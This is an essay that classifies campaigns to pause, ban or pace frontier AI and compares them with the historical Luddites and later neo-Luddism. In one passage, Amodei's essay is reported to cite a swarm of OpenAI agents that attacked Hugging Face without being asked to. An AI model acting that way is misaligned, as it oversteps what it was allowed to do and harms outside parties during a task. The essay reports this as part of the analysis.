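# Luddism, neo-Luddism and precaution: how to classify movements to halt or slow AI development

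## Who wants AI development stopped or slowed, and what they ask for

Since 2023, campaign groups, scientists, politicians and, more recently, employees of AI companies have called for AI development to stop, pause or slow down. Many of them fear that companies will build systems nobody can control. Others object to lost jobs, copied artwork, surveillance, or the water and electricity that data centres consume. Their critics often call them all Luddites, after the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817, but most of those given the name reject it. Whether it fits depends on what each group wants, and their demands differ.

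A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to a defined kind of AI development for a set time or until a stated condition holds. A ban is a prohibition with no planned end. The two differ in whether there is a lifting condition, meaning something that would have to be true for a group to accept that the halted work resume. Several campaigners say "ban" or "prohibition" for a halt that they would lift under conditions they spell out, and such a halt counts here as a pause.

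Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system roughly as capable as a person at most mental work. Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed test, which matters for any rule that forbids building them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

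### Demands for a halt

The first call to attract wide attention came in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. A week earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4, the most advanced language model at the time. In an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

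The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published a few days after the open letter, said that the pause would not affect AI research in general or products already on the market, and that only a handful of companies could train the systems it covered. It suggested using the total computation in a training run to judge whether a system was "more powerful". As a precedent, it cited the biologists who stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to write safety rules, and then went back to work.

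The Future of Life Institute's letter asked for a six-month pause in AI training but set no condition for resuming it other than the passage of time. The institute hoped that companies would use the six months to agree on how to proceed more safely, but conceded that the governance measures it wanted, such as oversight of large pools of computing power, would take longer. Training could have resumed with none of them in place. No pause followed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, had immediately objected that the letter did not go far enough and that the halt should be indefinite.

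Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and his group put a condition where the letter had a date. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) called for a pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, to last until developers can build such systems safely and the public has democratic control over them. A system would fall under the pause if it met any one of three criteria:

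- more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network)
- more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training
- capabilities that its developers expect to exceed those of GPT-4

PauseAI asks governments for a treaty signed by every UN member state and an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would approve training runs and deployments. To detect violations, the agency could track chips, monitor energy use, inspect data centres and chip factories, and reward whistleblowers. The group thinks the United States, or California alone, could and should start now, but it does not expect any country or company to hold back for long while rivals continue.

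PauseAI, whose members are by its own account mostly techno-optimists, says in its *FAQ* that it does not want to ban all AI. Almost all existing systems could continue, and so could most future ones. The proposal does not cover narrow tools such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis. The same answer describes "a ban on more powerful general AI systems" that would end once people know how to build "provably safe" AI and have it under democratic control. That makes it a pause, though "provably safe" is a much higher bar than "safely", the word used in the proposal, and the group does not say who would judge the proof.

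Two parts of PauseAI's proposal go further than its slogan. Training runs above a certain size would need the agency's approval, and PauseAI's example threshold is one billion parameters, a thousandth of the size that triggers the halt itself. In case it becomes possible to train a dangerous system on a home computer, the group also asks governments to consider limits on publishing training algorithms and on progress in computer hardware, including lithography (the printing of circuits onto chips) and quantum computing. Slowing chip development in general goes much further than pausing a few training runs, so it is better evidence than the main demand for anyone who wants to call PauseAI anti-technology.

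The condition may also never be met. PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, could have no solution, and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. Its pause could therefore last forever, but it is still a pause in the sense defined above because the group has said what would end it.

PauseAI has since reworded its headline, which by February 2025 no longer mentioned GPT-4 and asked for a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems" (PauseAI, 2025). A limit fixed at GPT-4 would cover a growing number of ordinary products, whereas the new wording applies only to the most advanced systems at any given time. The core demand was the same in November 2026, when hundreds of people marched through London with Pause AI UK to call for a pause in advanced AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *London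 protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. A similar march had taken place there that February.

Stop AI wants a full ban. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both formerly involved in PauseAI, launched the group in 2024, according to Fortune (2026). A Stop AI press release (2025) lists Derek Allen as a third co-founder. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Fortune that she had thrown Kirchner and Reichstadter out because they were pushing for civil disobedience that involved breaking the law. Stop AI adopted such civil disobedience as its method. According to its website, as quoted in UnHerd (2026), non-violent resistance is the only answer.

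In its written proposal, Stop AI asks governments to permanently ban developing smarter-than-human AI, which it equates with AGI, to prevent human extinction, mass job loss "and many other problems". In *Next Protest at OpenAI*, a notice for one of its demonstrations, the group addresses only the US government, demanding that it shut down OpenAI, close every other company building AGI, and permanently ban the work. In the same notice, the organisers explain that they offer no condition for lifting the ban because they believe no experiment could show that an AGI will stay safe indefinitely.

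If that argument is sound, PauseAI's condition could be met only if someone found a proof of safety that did not rest on experiments. The two groups might then end up defending the same permanent halt. They would still differ on whether any future discovery could change their minds, which is important for classifying them.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a new demand, limited to superintelligence. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The early signatories included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. By November 2025 more than 50,000 people had signed, according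 to the AI Safety Newsletter.

The statement's backers disagree about what to call it. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026, the date now given on its website), quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, saying that experts want to ban superintelligence. It also quotes Russell, who signed, saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and amounts to a requirement for adequate safety measures. Russell understates the demand, because under the statement's second condition a company with flawless safety measures would still have to wait until the public agreed. By the definitions used here, the statement calls for a pause that would end only when both the safety condition and the public consent condition were met.

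The institute's announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. The preamble to the statement, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, says companies aim to build AI that significantly outperforms all humans on *essentially all* cognitive tasks. Under the second wording, companies could go a good deal further before the prohibition applied. The signatories also don't name anyone who should impose it.

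The institute released a US poll on the same day, in which 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence appears to be based on a different result, that only 5% support the current unregulated development. That result doesn't establish his claim, because someone could want regulation and also want the United States to develop superintelligence first.

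A newer group, Stop The AI Race, directs a similar demand at specific leaders. In November 2026, shortly before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and asked the two presidents to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, enikos.gr reported in *«Stop The AI Race»*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had proposed a draft agreement in May, modelled on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

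### Demands for a slower pace

In the summer of 2026, people inside AI companies joined the campaign for a slowdown. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) described the letter as a request for help in building the means to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". Axios observed in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that some co-founders and chief scientists were now championing a campaign once led by AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres.

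Employees of frontier AI labs signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the technical and legal means that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that companies may be close to automating AI research itself, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition stops any single company or country from slowing down alone. Gold, reporting for CNN, wrote incorrectly that they had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development. thezvi, who printed the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories wanted mechanisms ready for later use, with no change of pace now.

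That wording let people with quite different views sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as @viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight to keep a pause from lasting forever. Nate Soares of MIRI complained from outside that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger.

The letter is an uncertain guide to opinion within the companies. Andrew Trask, whose count thezvi reprinted, matched the signatures against staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that roughly 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had signed. The most senior people signed at much higher rates. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and according to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had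 helped to shape the language. The letter is therefore better evidence of what some of the leadership was prepared to say in public than of a staff revolt.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and later went further in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

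Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The plan required that the slowdown not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and Amodei backed restrictions on chip exports for that purpose, as The Indian Express noted in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

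Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He also wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing. Depending on the details, such a speed limit could come close to a pause on one kind of development. Yet in the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great,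 and that AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

Amodei's argument about authoritarian states counts only against a halt that those states do not join. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asked him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei's other two arguments suggest that he would not, but he has not said so.

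| Demand | Date | What would stop or slow | Who should act | Lifting condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter | March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | None beyond the passing of at least six months |
| PauseAI | Founded May 2023; wording of February 2025 | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | Governments, by treaty | Knowledge of how to build them safely, plus democratic control |
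| Stop AI | Founded 2024 | All development of smarter-than-human AI | Governments, above all that of the US | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public buy-in |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | July 2026 | Nothing yet; the aim is to have tools for slowing down | US government, through an international effort | Does not apply |
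| Amodei | September 2026; legislative principles added in November | The rate at which models become more capable | AI companies and governments | Does not apply, since training continues |

### Resistance on other grounds

Many people who resist AI give little thought to superintelligence, and their aims don't depend on whether AI could wipe out humanity. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI in writing scripts. Illustrators have sued the makers of image generators for using their work as training data without permission. Residents oppose data centres because of the water, power and land they use, and some people refuse to use chatbots. Most of these people want something local or contractual, such as a clause in a collective agreement, payment or the refusal of a building permit, while others want to be left alone.

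In autumn 2026 some of these people joined forces with those who do hold such a view. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched in August, called a walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the union National Nurses United and the environmental group Food & Water Watch as partners alongside Stop the AI Race. The organisers accuse AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and spying on communities. They also quote employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who think that AI might kill everyone. They present the 1982 nuclear freeze march in New York as a forerunner, and they link to the announcement of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI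 development.

KQED reported rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses in *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Only about two dozen people turned up outside OpenAI's office, some with signs about water and data centres. The protesters wanted AI development paused so that the public and Congress could set guardrails. Lawmakers could meet that condition without anyone having solved the alignment problem.

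Whether "Luddite" is the right word for these movements affects how others should respond to them. People who use it as a criticism usually mean that the other side dislikes technology and would oppose it whatever the evidence. If that is true of PauseAI, the group would still oppose AI development after its condition for lifting a pause was met, and a government could not satisfy it with years of safety research. If it is false, calling the group Luddite does not answer its claims about risk, which need to be judged on their merits. The label has different consequences for a nurses' union, whose members may want a say in how hospitals use AI without objecting to the technology itself. Whether any of these movements is Luddite depends first on what the Luddites were fighting for.

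## The Luddites of 1811 to 1817: what they opposed and why

The Luddites broke machines in three textile regions of England: the hosiery districts around Nottingham, the woollen towns of the West Riding of Yorkshire, and the cotton towns of Lancashire and Cheshire. They signed letters in the name of General Ludd, after a Ned Lud who had supposedly smashed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779. Most attacks happened in 1811 and 1812, with isolated ones as late as 1816. The Luddites in each region did different work and had different complaints, so a claim that is true of one region may not be true of the others.

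Workers had broken machines long before 1811. Carl Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* dates the first major recorded case to 1675, when silk weavers in London spent four days smashing and burning new looms. In the late 1770s Nottingham's stocking makers destroyed about 300 frames belonging to Samuel Need, an employer who had given evidence to Parliament against their demands.

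By 1811 textile workers had also tried most of the lawful alternatives. Old statutes had restricted who could work in the woollen trades and what equipment they could use. In 1809 Parliament repealed the ban on hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship. According to Joel Mokyr's *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (1992), it also repealed a 1551 law that year against the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap (the fuzzy surface) of woollen cloth. Weavers sent in petitions, one reportedly with 130,000 signatures, but gained nothing substantial. When they held mass meetings in Manchester, soldiers shot two of them dead. The weavers won a 20% pay rise through a two-week strike, but lost it after trade slumped in late 1810.

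They petitioned again in 1811, with 40,000 signatures from Manchester, 30,000 from Scotland and 7,000 from Bolton, according to the chapter on the Luddites in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). Open bargaining was also risky because an Act of 1799 had outlawed trade unions, as Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* notes. Meanwhile, food prices had risen sharply.

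### Framework knitters in the Midlands

Framework knitters made stockings on the stocking frame, a hand-worked knitting machine in use for about two hundred years. They earned their living from it and had no reason to want it gone. They complained that the hosiers, the merchants who ran the trade, cut piece rates, paid in goods instead of money, and took on workers who had not served an apprenticeship. Some hosiers also used larger frames to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from a broad piece of knitted cloth and sewn together, whereas a good stocking came off the frame already shaped.

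The campaign began in February and early March 1811, when knitters in the village of Arnold broke into workshops, removed the jack-wires from the frames, and left them in local churches. This did no lasting damage, and the owners could have the wires back once they agreed to fair rates and the other demands, but they did not agree. On 11 March a large crowd of country knitters took their complaints to the hosiers in Nottingham market place, where magistrates dispersed them. That night some of the crowd destroyed about 60 frames at Arnold.

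A fortnight later a public meeting condemned the attacks and resolved to restore piece rates to their earlier level. After a few more incidents the district went quiet until the autumn. This is some of the best evidence about what the knitters wanted, because a pay rise brought several months of near peace even though no one gave up a machine.

Trade then got worse, and hosiers brought in more of the "wide" frames. Threatening letters came first, and then on the night of 10 November a group attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. A defender shot one of the attackers dead, but the others got in and destroyed every wide frame, leaving the standard frames alone. The New Yorker's *Rethinking the Luddites in the Age of A.I* recounts that by mid-December a London newspaper was reporting 900 broken lace frames.

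As the attacks spread into Derbyshire and Leicestershire, the knitters also began breaking some standard frames when the owners paid reduced wages or employed women to work them. Griffin explains that wide frames let hosiers replace men with cheaper female labour. Besides the trade's wages and standards, the knitters were therefore defending men's hold on it, which sympathetic accounts tend to leave out.

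Frame-breaking suited the way the trade worked. *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) quotes an 1814 letter in which the town clerk of Nottingham explained that most firms rented frames to their knitters and controlled the knitters that way. Destroying a frame therefore cost the employer money, while the knitter who used it usually lost no property of his own. It also stopped knitters in scattered cottages from secretly working during a strike.

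### Croppers in Yorkshire

Croppers finished woollen cloth by raising the nap and then cutting it level with hand shears. The gig mill mechanised the raising, and the shearing frame mechanised the cutting. Few workers had as much control over their trade as the croppers. They objected to the machines themselves, because the machines did the work they were paid for.

The croppers made their first attacks on 22 February 1812, on shearing frames at Marsh and Crosland Moor near Huddersfield. The campaign reached Leeds after more attacks in late March. Within a fortnight, Griffin writes, most frames outside the largest mills were wrecked or out of action, some because their owners had disabled them. The croppers then turned to the large mills. On 9 April about 300 people destroyed the frames, shears and cloth at Joseph Foster's mill near Wakefield. Three days later another group attacked William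 Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, but soldiers stationed there held them off, and two attackers died.

After that defeat some croppers decided to kill the owners. Cartwright survived an attempt on his life, but attackers fatally shot William Horsfall, who owned a mill at Marsden, as he rode home from Huddersfield market. Luddites later raided houses for weapons and, by some reports, swore secret oaths and practised military drill.

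The croppers' language could also be revolutionary. A Yorkshire leaflet of early 1812 called on croppers, weavers and the general public to take up arms and bring down the king, his son and their ministers. In an essay on Murray State University's website, Kevin Binfield, editor of *Writings of the Luddites* (2004), contrasts this with the Midlands, where such threats were less consistent. The knitters could appeal to a legal document, the Charter of the Company of Framework Knitters, while the croppers had no charter and no formal trade organisation based on one.

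### Weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire

In the cotton districts the machine at issue was the power loom, which could replace hand weavers, but it was one complaint among several. On 13 April 1812 spinners from Stockport and carters and colliers from nearby villages took part in a food riot in Macclesfield. The next day the same group broke the windows of a steam-powered factory at Edgley, damaged other mills and manufacturers' houses, then returned to the factory, forced their way in and smashed the looms. At Middleton the defenders of another steam-powered weaving mill fired on a large crowd and killed several people.

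Lancashire is weak evidence for any theory of what Luddites thought about machines. Colliers joined the attacks there even though power looms didn't threaten their work, which Griffin takes as a sign that whole communities were involved, beyond the trade directly affected. Artisans' unions, secret committees of weavers and political radicals were all active around Manchester, and Binfield found their motives hard to separate. Lancashire also saw relatively little machine-breaking, which soon gave way to arms raids and oath-taking.

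### Troops, a new capital crime and the York trials

The government deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites, which Hobsbawm describes as a much larger force than the army Wellington took to Portugal and Spain in 1808. In Nottingham, a secret committee of officials and leading hosiers set up a £2,000 fund to reward informers. But according to Hobsbawm, nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite, although many small masters must have known who had broken their frames.

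On 20 March 1812 Parliament's *Frame Breaking Act* raised the maximum penalty for destroying a stocking or lace frame from fourteen years' transportation, meaning exile to a penal colony, to death. Anyone who had another person's frame at home also had to report damage to the owner, normally within 24 hours, and appear before a magistrate within 48. Failing to report the damage was itself a crime. According to Hansard, one speaker in the Commons debate that February objected that the only certainty was that such a law might cost men their lives without stopping the offences. Parliament repealed the Act in 1813 but restored the death penalty in 1817.

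The 1812 Act protected machinery in the hosiery and lace trades, including mills that prepared yarn for them. It did not cover shearing frames or power looms, so prosecutors charged the Yorkshire croppers with other capital crimes. A special court sat at York from 2 to 12 January 1813, and the official *Report of proceedings under Commissions of Oyer & Terminer and Gaol Delivery* covers 64 accused. On 8 January the authorities hanged George Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith for Horsfall's murder. The Luddite Bicentenary blog describes the execution in *8th January 1813* (2013).

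*12th January 1813* (2013), on the same blog, reprints in full the judge's remarks at the end of the trials. The judge condemned fifteen more men to death, ten for burglary, robbery or seizing weapons and five for the attack on Cartwright's mill. One of the ten, John Lumb, later had his sentence changed to transportation for life. The judge sentenced six others to seven years' transportation for their part in administering a secret oath. Thirteen prisoners went free because the prosecution brought no charges against them.

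The other fourteen condemned men were hanged on 16 January. Executed Today's *1813*, a history of the hangings, claims that most of them had attacked the mill, but the judge named only five. None of the seventeen men hanged at York died for machine-breaking alone: three were hanged for murder, nine for robbery or burglary, and five for an armed assault on a mill whose machines they never reached.

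The judge, Baron Thomson, told the condemned men that they had joined together because of "a strange delusion" that machinery in the woollen trade harmed people who did the work by hand.

### What historians disagree about

Hobsbawm wrote his essay against historians who saw machine-breakers as lashing out blindly in their misery. He separated two kinds of machine-breaking. In the first, which he called "collective bargaining by riot", workers wreck property to hurt an employer and have no special hostility to the machine. He put the Midlands Luddites in this group. In the second, workers object to the new machines themselves, especially those that save labour. Hobsbawm accepted that the shearmen, as croppers were called in the west of England, had fought machines in this way.

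Even these workers, he argued, did not oppose technical progress as such. They wanted to keep their jobs and their customary standard of living, in which he included freedom and dignity. When a machine threatened neither, they left it alone. Lancashire rioters in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. Printers put up little resistance to power presses after 1815, because the presses did them little harm.

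Hobsbawm overstates his case when he says that the Midlands attacks "were not ... directed against new machinery at all". Griffin describes the wide frames as new, and at Bulwell the attackers targeted them and spared the rest. The knitters did object to a type of machine, but they later broke standard frames that hosiers were running at low wages, so the width of the frame can't have been their only complaint.

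Thompson gave more weight to custom and law. In a passage that Griffin quotes, he placed Luddism at a "crisis point in the abrogation of paternalist legislation", when Parliament stopped protecting the trades and left them to the market against the wishes of the people who worked in them. He thought the Luddites were defending rules they still considered binding. In one of their songs, which Macmillan quotes, they called for "full fashioned work at the old fashioned price", backed by both custom and law. The order of events also supports Thompson, since the repeals and failed petitions came before Luddism. But his account fits some places better than others. Griffin reports Matthew Roberts's finding that trade unionism and appeals to the law mattered a good deal in Nottingham but were not central among village knitters.

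Binfield's edition lets readers test such theories against what the Luddites wrote. It contains nearly 200 documents beyond the selection that Binfield has put online in *Luddites and Luddism*. According to the British Society for Literature and Science's review of *Writings of the Luddites* (2017), the writers in all the regions linked themselves to earlier industrial protests and opposed a whole network of oppressive economic practices, of which machines were only a part. It is hard to tell from an anonymous letter meant to frighten an employer what its writer sincerely believed, and the reviewer notes that Binfield does not treat such letters as a full account of the movement.

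The technology journalist Brian Merchant brought the sympathetic reading to a wide audience in *Blood in the Machine* (2023). He argues that the Luddites defended workers' rights and did not oppose technology in general. Even an unfriendly review, the Washington Free Beacon's *Learning From the Luddites*, says the book argues clearly that the Luddites judged each innovation by what it would do to their own well-being. The Australian magazine Overland quotes a phrase that sums up their test, "machinery hurtful to commonality", meaning machinery that harms the common good.

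The evidence from all three regions supports Merchant's view that the Luddites did not oppose technology in general. Overland's summary of his book suggests a stronger claim, that they objected only to how employers used machines, and the evidence for this is weaker. The claim describes the knitters well, but it is hard to see how employers could have used shearing frames at scale without destroying the croppers' trade. Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*, a university history article otherwise sympathetic to the Luddites, states that they opposed shearing frames and mechanical looms.

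Mokyr makes the most developed version of the contrary case. He argues that a new technique usually makes a society richer but hurts the people whose skills lose their value. Those people cannot stop the technique by competing with it, so they turn to laws, strikes, arson or violence. They are often better organised than the people who benefit, because the gains are spread thinly over many consumers. In Mokyr's view, when they succeed, a small and selfish group gets its way at everyone else's expense.

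Mokyr's "classic example" is the gig mill. Parliament banned it in 1551, and Mokyr finds that the ban held until the last decades of the eighteenth century. He adds that the industry in the west of England, where resistance was well organised, lost out to other regions and declined. Hobsbawm agrees at least that resistance could cause delay. In 1802 the shearmen of Wiltshire burned barns and hayricks and attacked mills, and a petition of 1816 recalled that the town of Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war. On this evidence, the croppers' trade had kept out a machine for generations, and "resistance to innovation" fairly describes what the Yorkshire men were doing.

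Mokyr and Hobsbawm make much the same prediction about which machines workers will fight. The history of scribbling engines, which prepared wool for spinning, is consistent with both views. In Yorkshire, workers soon accepted the engines because small workshops there did scribbling as one of several jobs. In the west of England, men whose only work was scribbling resisted for much longer. The two historians differ over how to weigh the losses of a few against the gains of the many, and further evidence about 1812 will not settle that disagreement.

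Mokyr also concedes in a footnote that dislike of new machinery only partly inspired the Luddites. A reviewer for the libertarian magazine Reason treats Luddism as an attempt to stop technological advance, but accepts that the knitters and croppers "were clearly worse off" even as the average Briton gained. If so, the croppers were right about their own prospects when they held the belief that Baron Thomson called a "delusion".

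### A definition by features

| Feature | Midlands | Yorkshire | Lancashire and Cheshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who objected | Framework knitters | Croppers | Weavers, with spinners, colliers and others |
| To what | Wide frames, cut-ups, unapprenticed labour, low rates, payment in goods | Shearing frames and gig mills | Power looms, low wages, dear food |
| On what ground | Lost earnings and broken trade custom | Loss of a skilled trade that the law had once protected | Loss of livelihood and hunger; for some, radical politics |
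| By what means | Petitions, removal of frame parts, threats, selective breaking | Machine-breaking, assassination, arms raids | Petitions, strikes, threats, riot, some machine-breaking, arms raids |
| What would have satisfied them | Restored rates and trade rules | Withdrawal of the machines; for some, a new government | Probably better wages, cheaper food and no power looms; for radicals, political reform |

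Luddism was a movement of skilled textile workers and their neighbours against particular machines, or particular uses of machines, that threatened their livelihoods and broke the customs of their trades. They complained of harm to themselves that had already begun or that they could see in nearby mills. They turned to force after petitions and bargaining had failed. Most would probably have stopped if employers had restored the old terms or, in the north, removed the new machines, though the Yorkshire leaflet shows that a few wanted much more.

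Machine-breaking alone does not make a movement Luddite in this sense, since Northumberland miners burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s to get higher wages. Hostility to technology in general does not belong in the definition either, because the Luddites of all three regions attacked some machines and kept earning their living with others.

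## Neo-Luddism: two traditions under one name

Some people who object to modern technology in general call themselves Luddites, but they took up the name only around 1990. The machine-breakers left behind "no ongoing movement or official creed", according to the American magazine Books & Culture. For 180 years "Luddite" was a little-used word for someone with an irrational and violent fear of machines, until a circle of American environmentalists adopted it. MIT Technology Review (1997) expressed astonishment that the Wall Street Journal and other newspapers were by then reporting on a movement of "neo-Luddites".

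Anti-industrial neo-Luddism is the view that modern technology as a system harms people and nature, and that people should dismantle or refuse most of it. More recently, writers on the left have claimed the name neo-Luddism for the different view that workers and the public should resist technology used to exploit them, without opposing technology as such. This second view is labour neo-Luddism.

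The two views differ on whether a machine would become acceptable if the people who work with it controlled it. Labour neo-Luddites usually think it would. Jerry Mander, a leading anti-industrial writer, held that a nuclear power plant would be dangerous, expensive and centralising even if saints ran it.

In everyday use, people apply the word more loosely. The Conversation uses it for New York's Luddite Club, whose young members use flip phones and avoid screens, and for entrepreneurs who believe in technology but want companies to take more care over its dangers. The entrepreneurs belong to neither tradition, since they accept industrial society and their complaint is not about exploitation.

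### The case against industrial technology

Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, published *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990) soon after finishing a book about people whom asbestos, pesticides, radiation and other products of modern industry had made ill. She sets out three principles:

- Neo-Luddites "are not anti-technology". They oppose technologies that destroy lives and communities, and those that come from a worldview centred on rationality, material acquisition and technological development.
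- All technologies are political. Their makers design them to serve particular interests, so they are not neutral tools that anyone can turn to good or evil.
- Personal benefit is a poor guide. Someone who couldn't live without a word processor may overlook the workers whom toxic chemicals harm in electronics factories.

Glendinning then names six kinds of technology to dismantle: nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, television, electromagnetic and computer technologies. She says that nuclear technologies cause disease and death at every stage of the fuel cycle, that television works as "a centralized mind-controlling force", and that computers concentrate political power and cut people off from direct experience. She wants to replace them with solar, wind and water power run by communities, organic farming and medicine, and tools simple enough for their users to understand and design.

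Her first principle is hard to reconcile with that list. Taken literally, "chemical technologies" and "electromagnetic technologies" include most medicines, radio and probably the electricity grid. Glendinning accepts some tools but opposes most of the technology that distinguishes industrial societies from earlier ones. She also presents no evidence in the essay for several of the harms she alleges, such as stress and disease from electromagnetic radiation in general.

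Kirkpatrick Sale gave the movement a history in *Rebels Against the Future* (1995), which covers both the original Luddites and the present. He drew seven lessons from the Luddite revolt that began in 1811, including that technologies are never neutral, that industrialism always brings upheaval, and that the state will always defend industrialism, "making revolt futile and reform ineffectual". Sale still thought resistance was necessary, but he saw its task as making people debate whether industrial society could last. Elon University's database of predictions has extracts from the lessons.

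In *The Neo-Luddites*, a survey hosted by the Anarchist Library, Sale counts as part of the movement victims of asbestos, opponents of nuclear power, Indian villagers resisting dams, saboteurs of logging equipment, French farmers defending their subsidies, and opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement. Many of them wanted to stop one project or get better terms, and did not oppose industry as a whole. The survey is good evidence of how much discontent there was, but its category is too broad to be much help in classifying anyone.

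Ted Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995, made the most systematic argument against reform. In *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), he argued that people cannot keep the good parts of modern technology and discard the bad, because technology is a single system whose parts depend on one another. Modern medicine, for example, needs chemistry, physics and computing, and these need an advanced economy to fund and equip them.

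Kaczynski also argued that people lose freedom through a series of choices that each look harmless. The car, for example, at first gave its owner an extra way to travel. Once most people had one, towns spread out until many residents could no longer manage without one. He thought any limit on a technology would have to hold forever against constant pressure to abandon it. He concluded that only the end of the whole system could restore freedom.

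Kaczynski's claim that the parts of the technological system depend on one another is stronger than his conclusion that none of them can be removed. The blogger Singer, who admires Mander, points out that even a small rooftop solar installation needs mining, smelting, chemicals and shipping between continents, which is a problem for Glendinning's programme. But Sale reports that campaigners stopped the American supersonic airliner and the supercollider (a giant particle accelerator), and that the United States had commissioned no new nuclear plants since 1978. Kaczynski could have answered that such victories do not last, and American utilities did later build reactors again, but the airliner and the supercollider are harder for him to explain.

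Sale thought Kaczynski's essay was badly written, but Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back* quotes Sale admitting that "the Unabomber and I share a great many views". They disagreed about violence. The statement Sale helped write for a 1996 neo-Luddite congress in Ohio defined neo-Luddites as people who reject violence.

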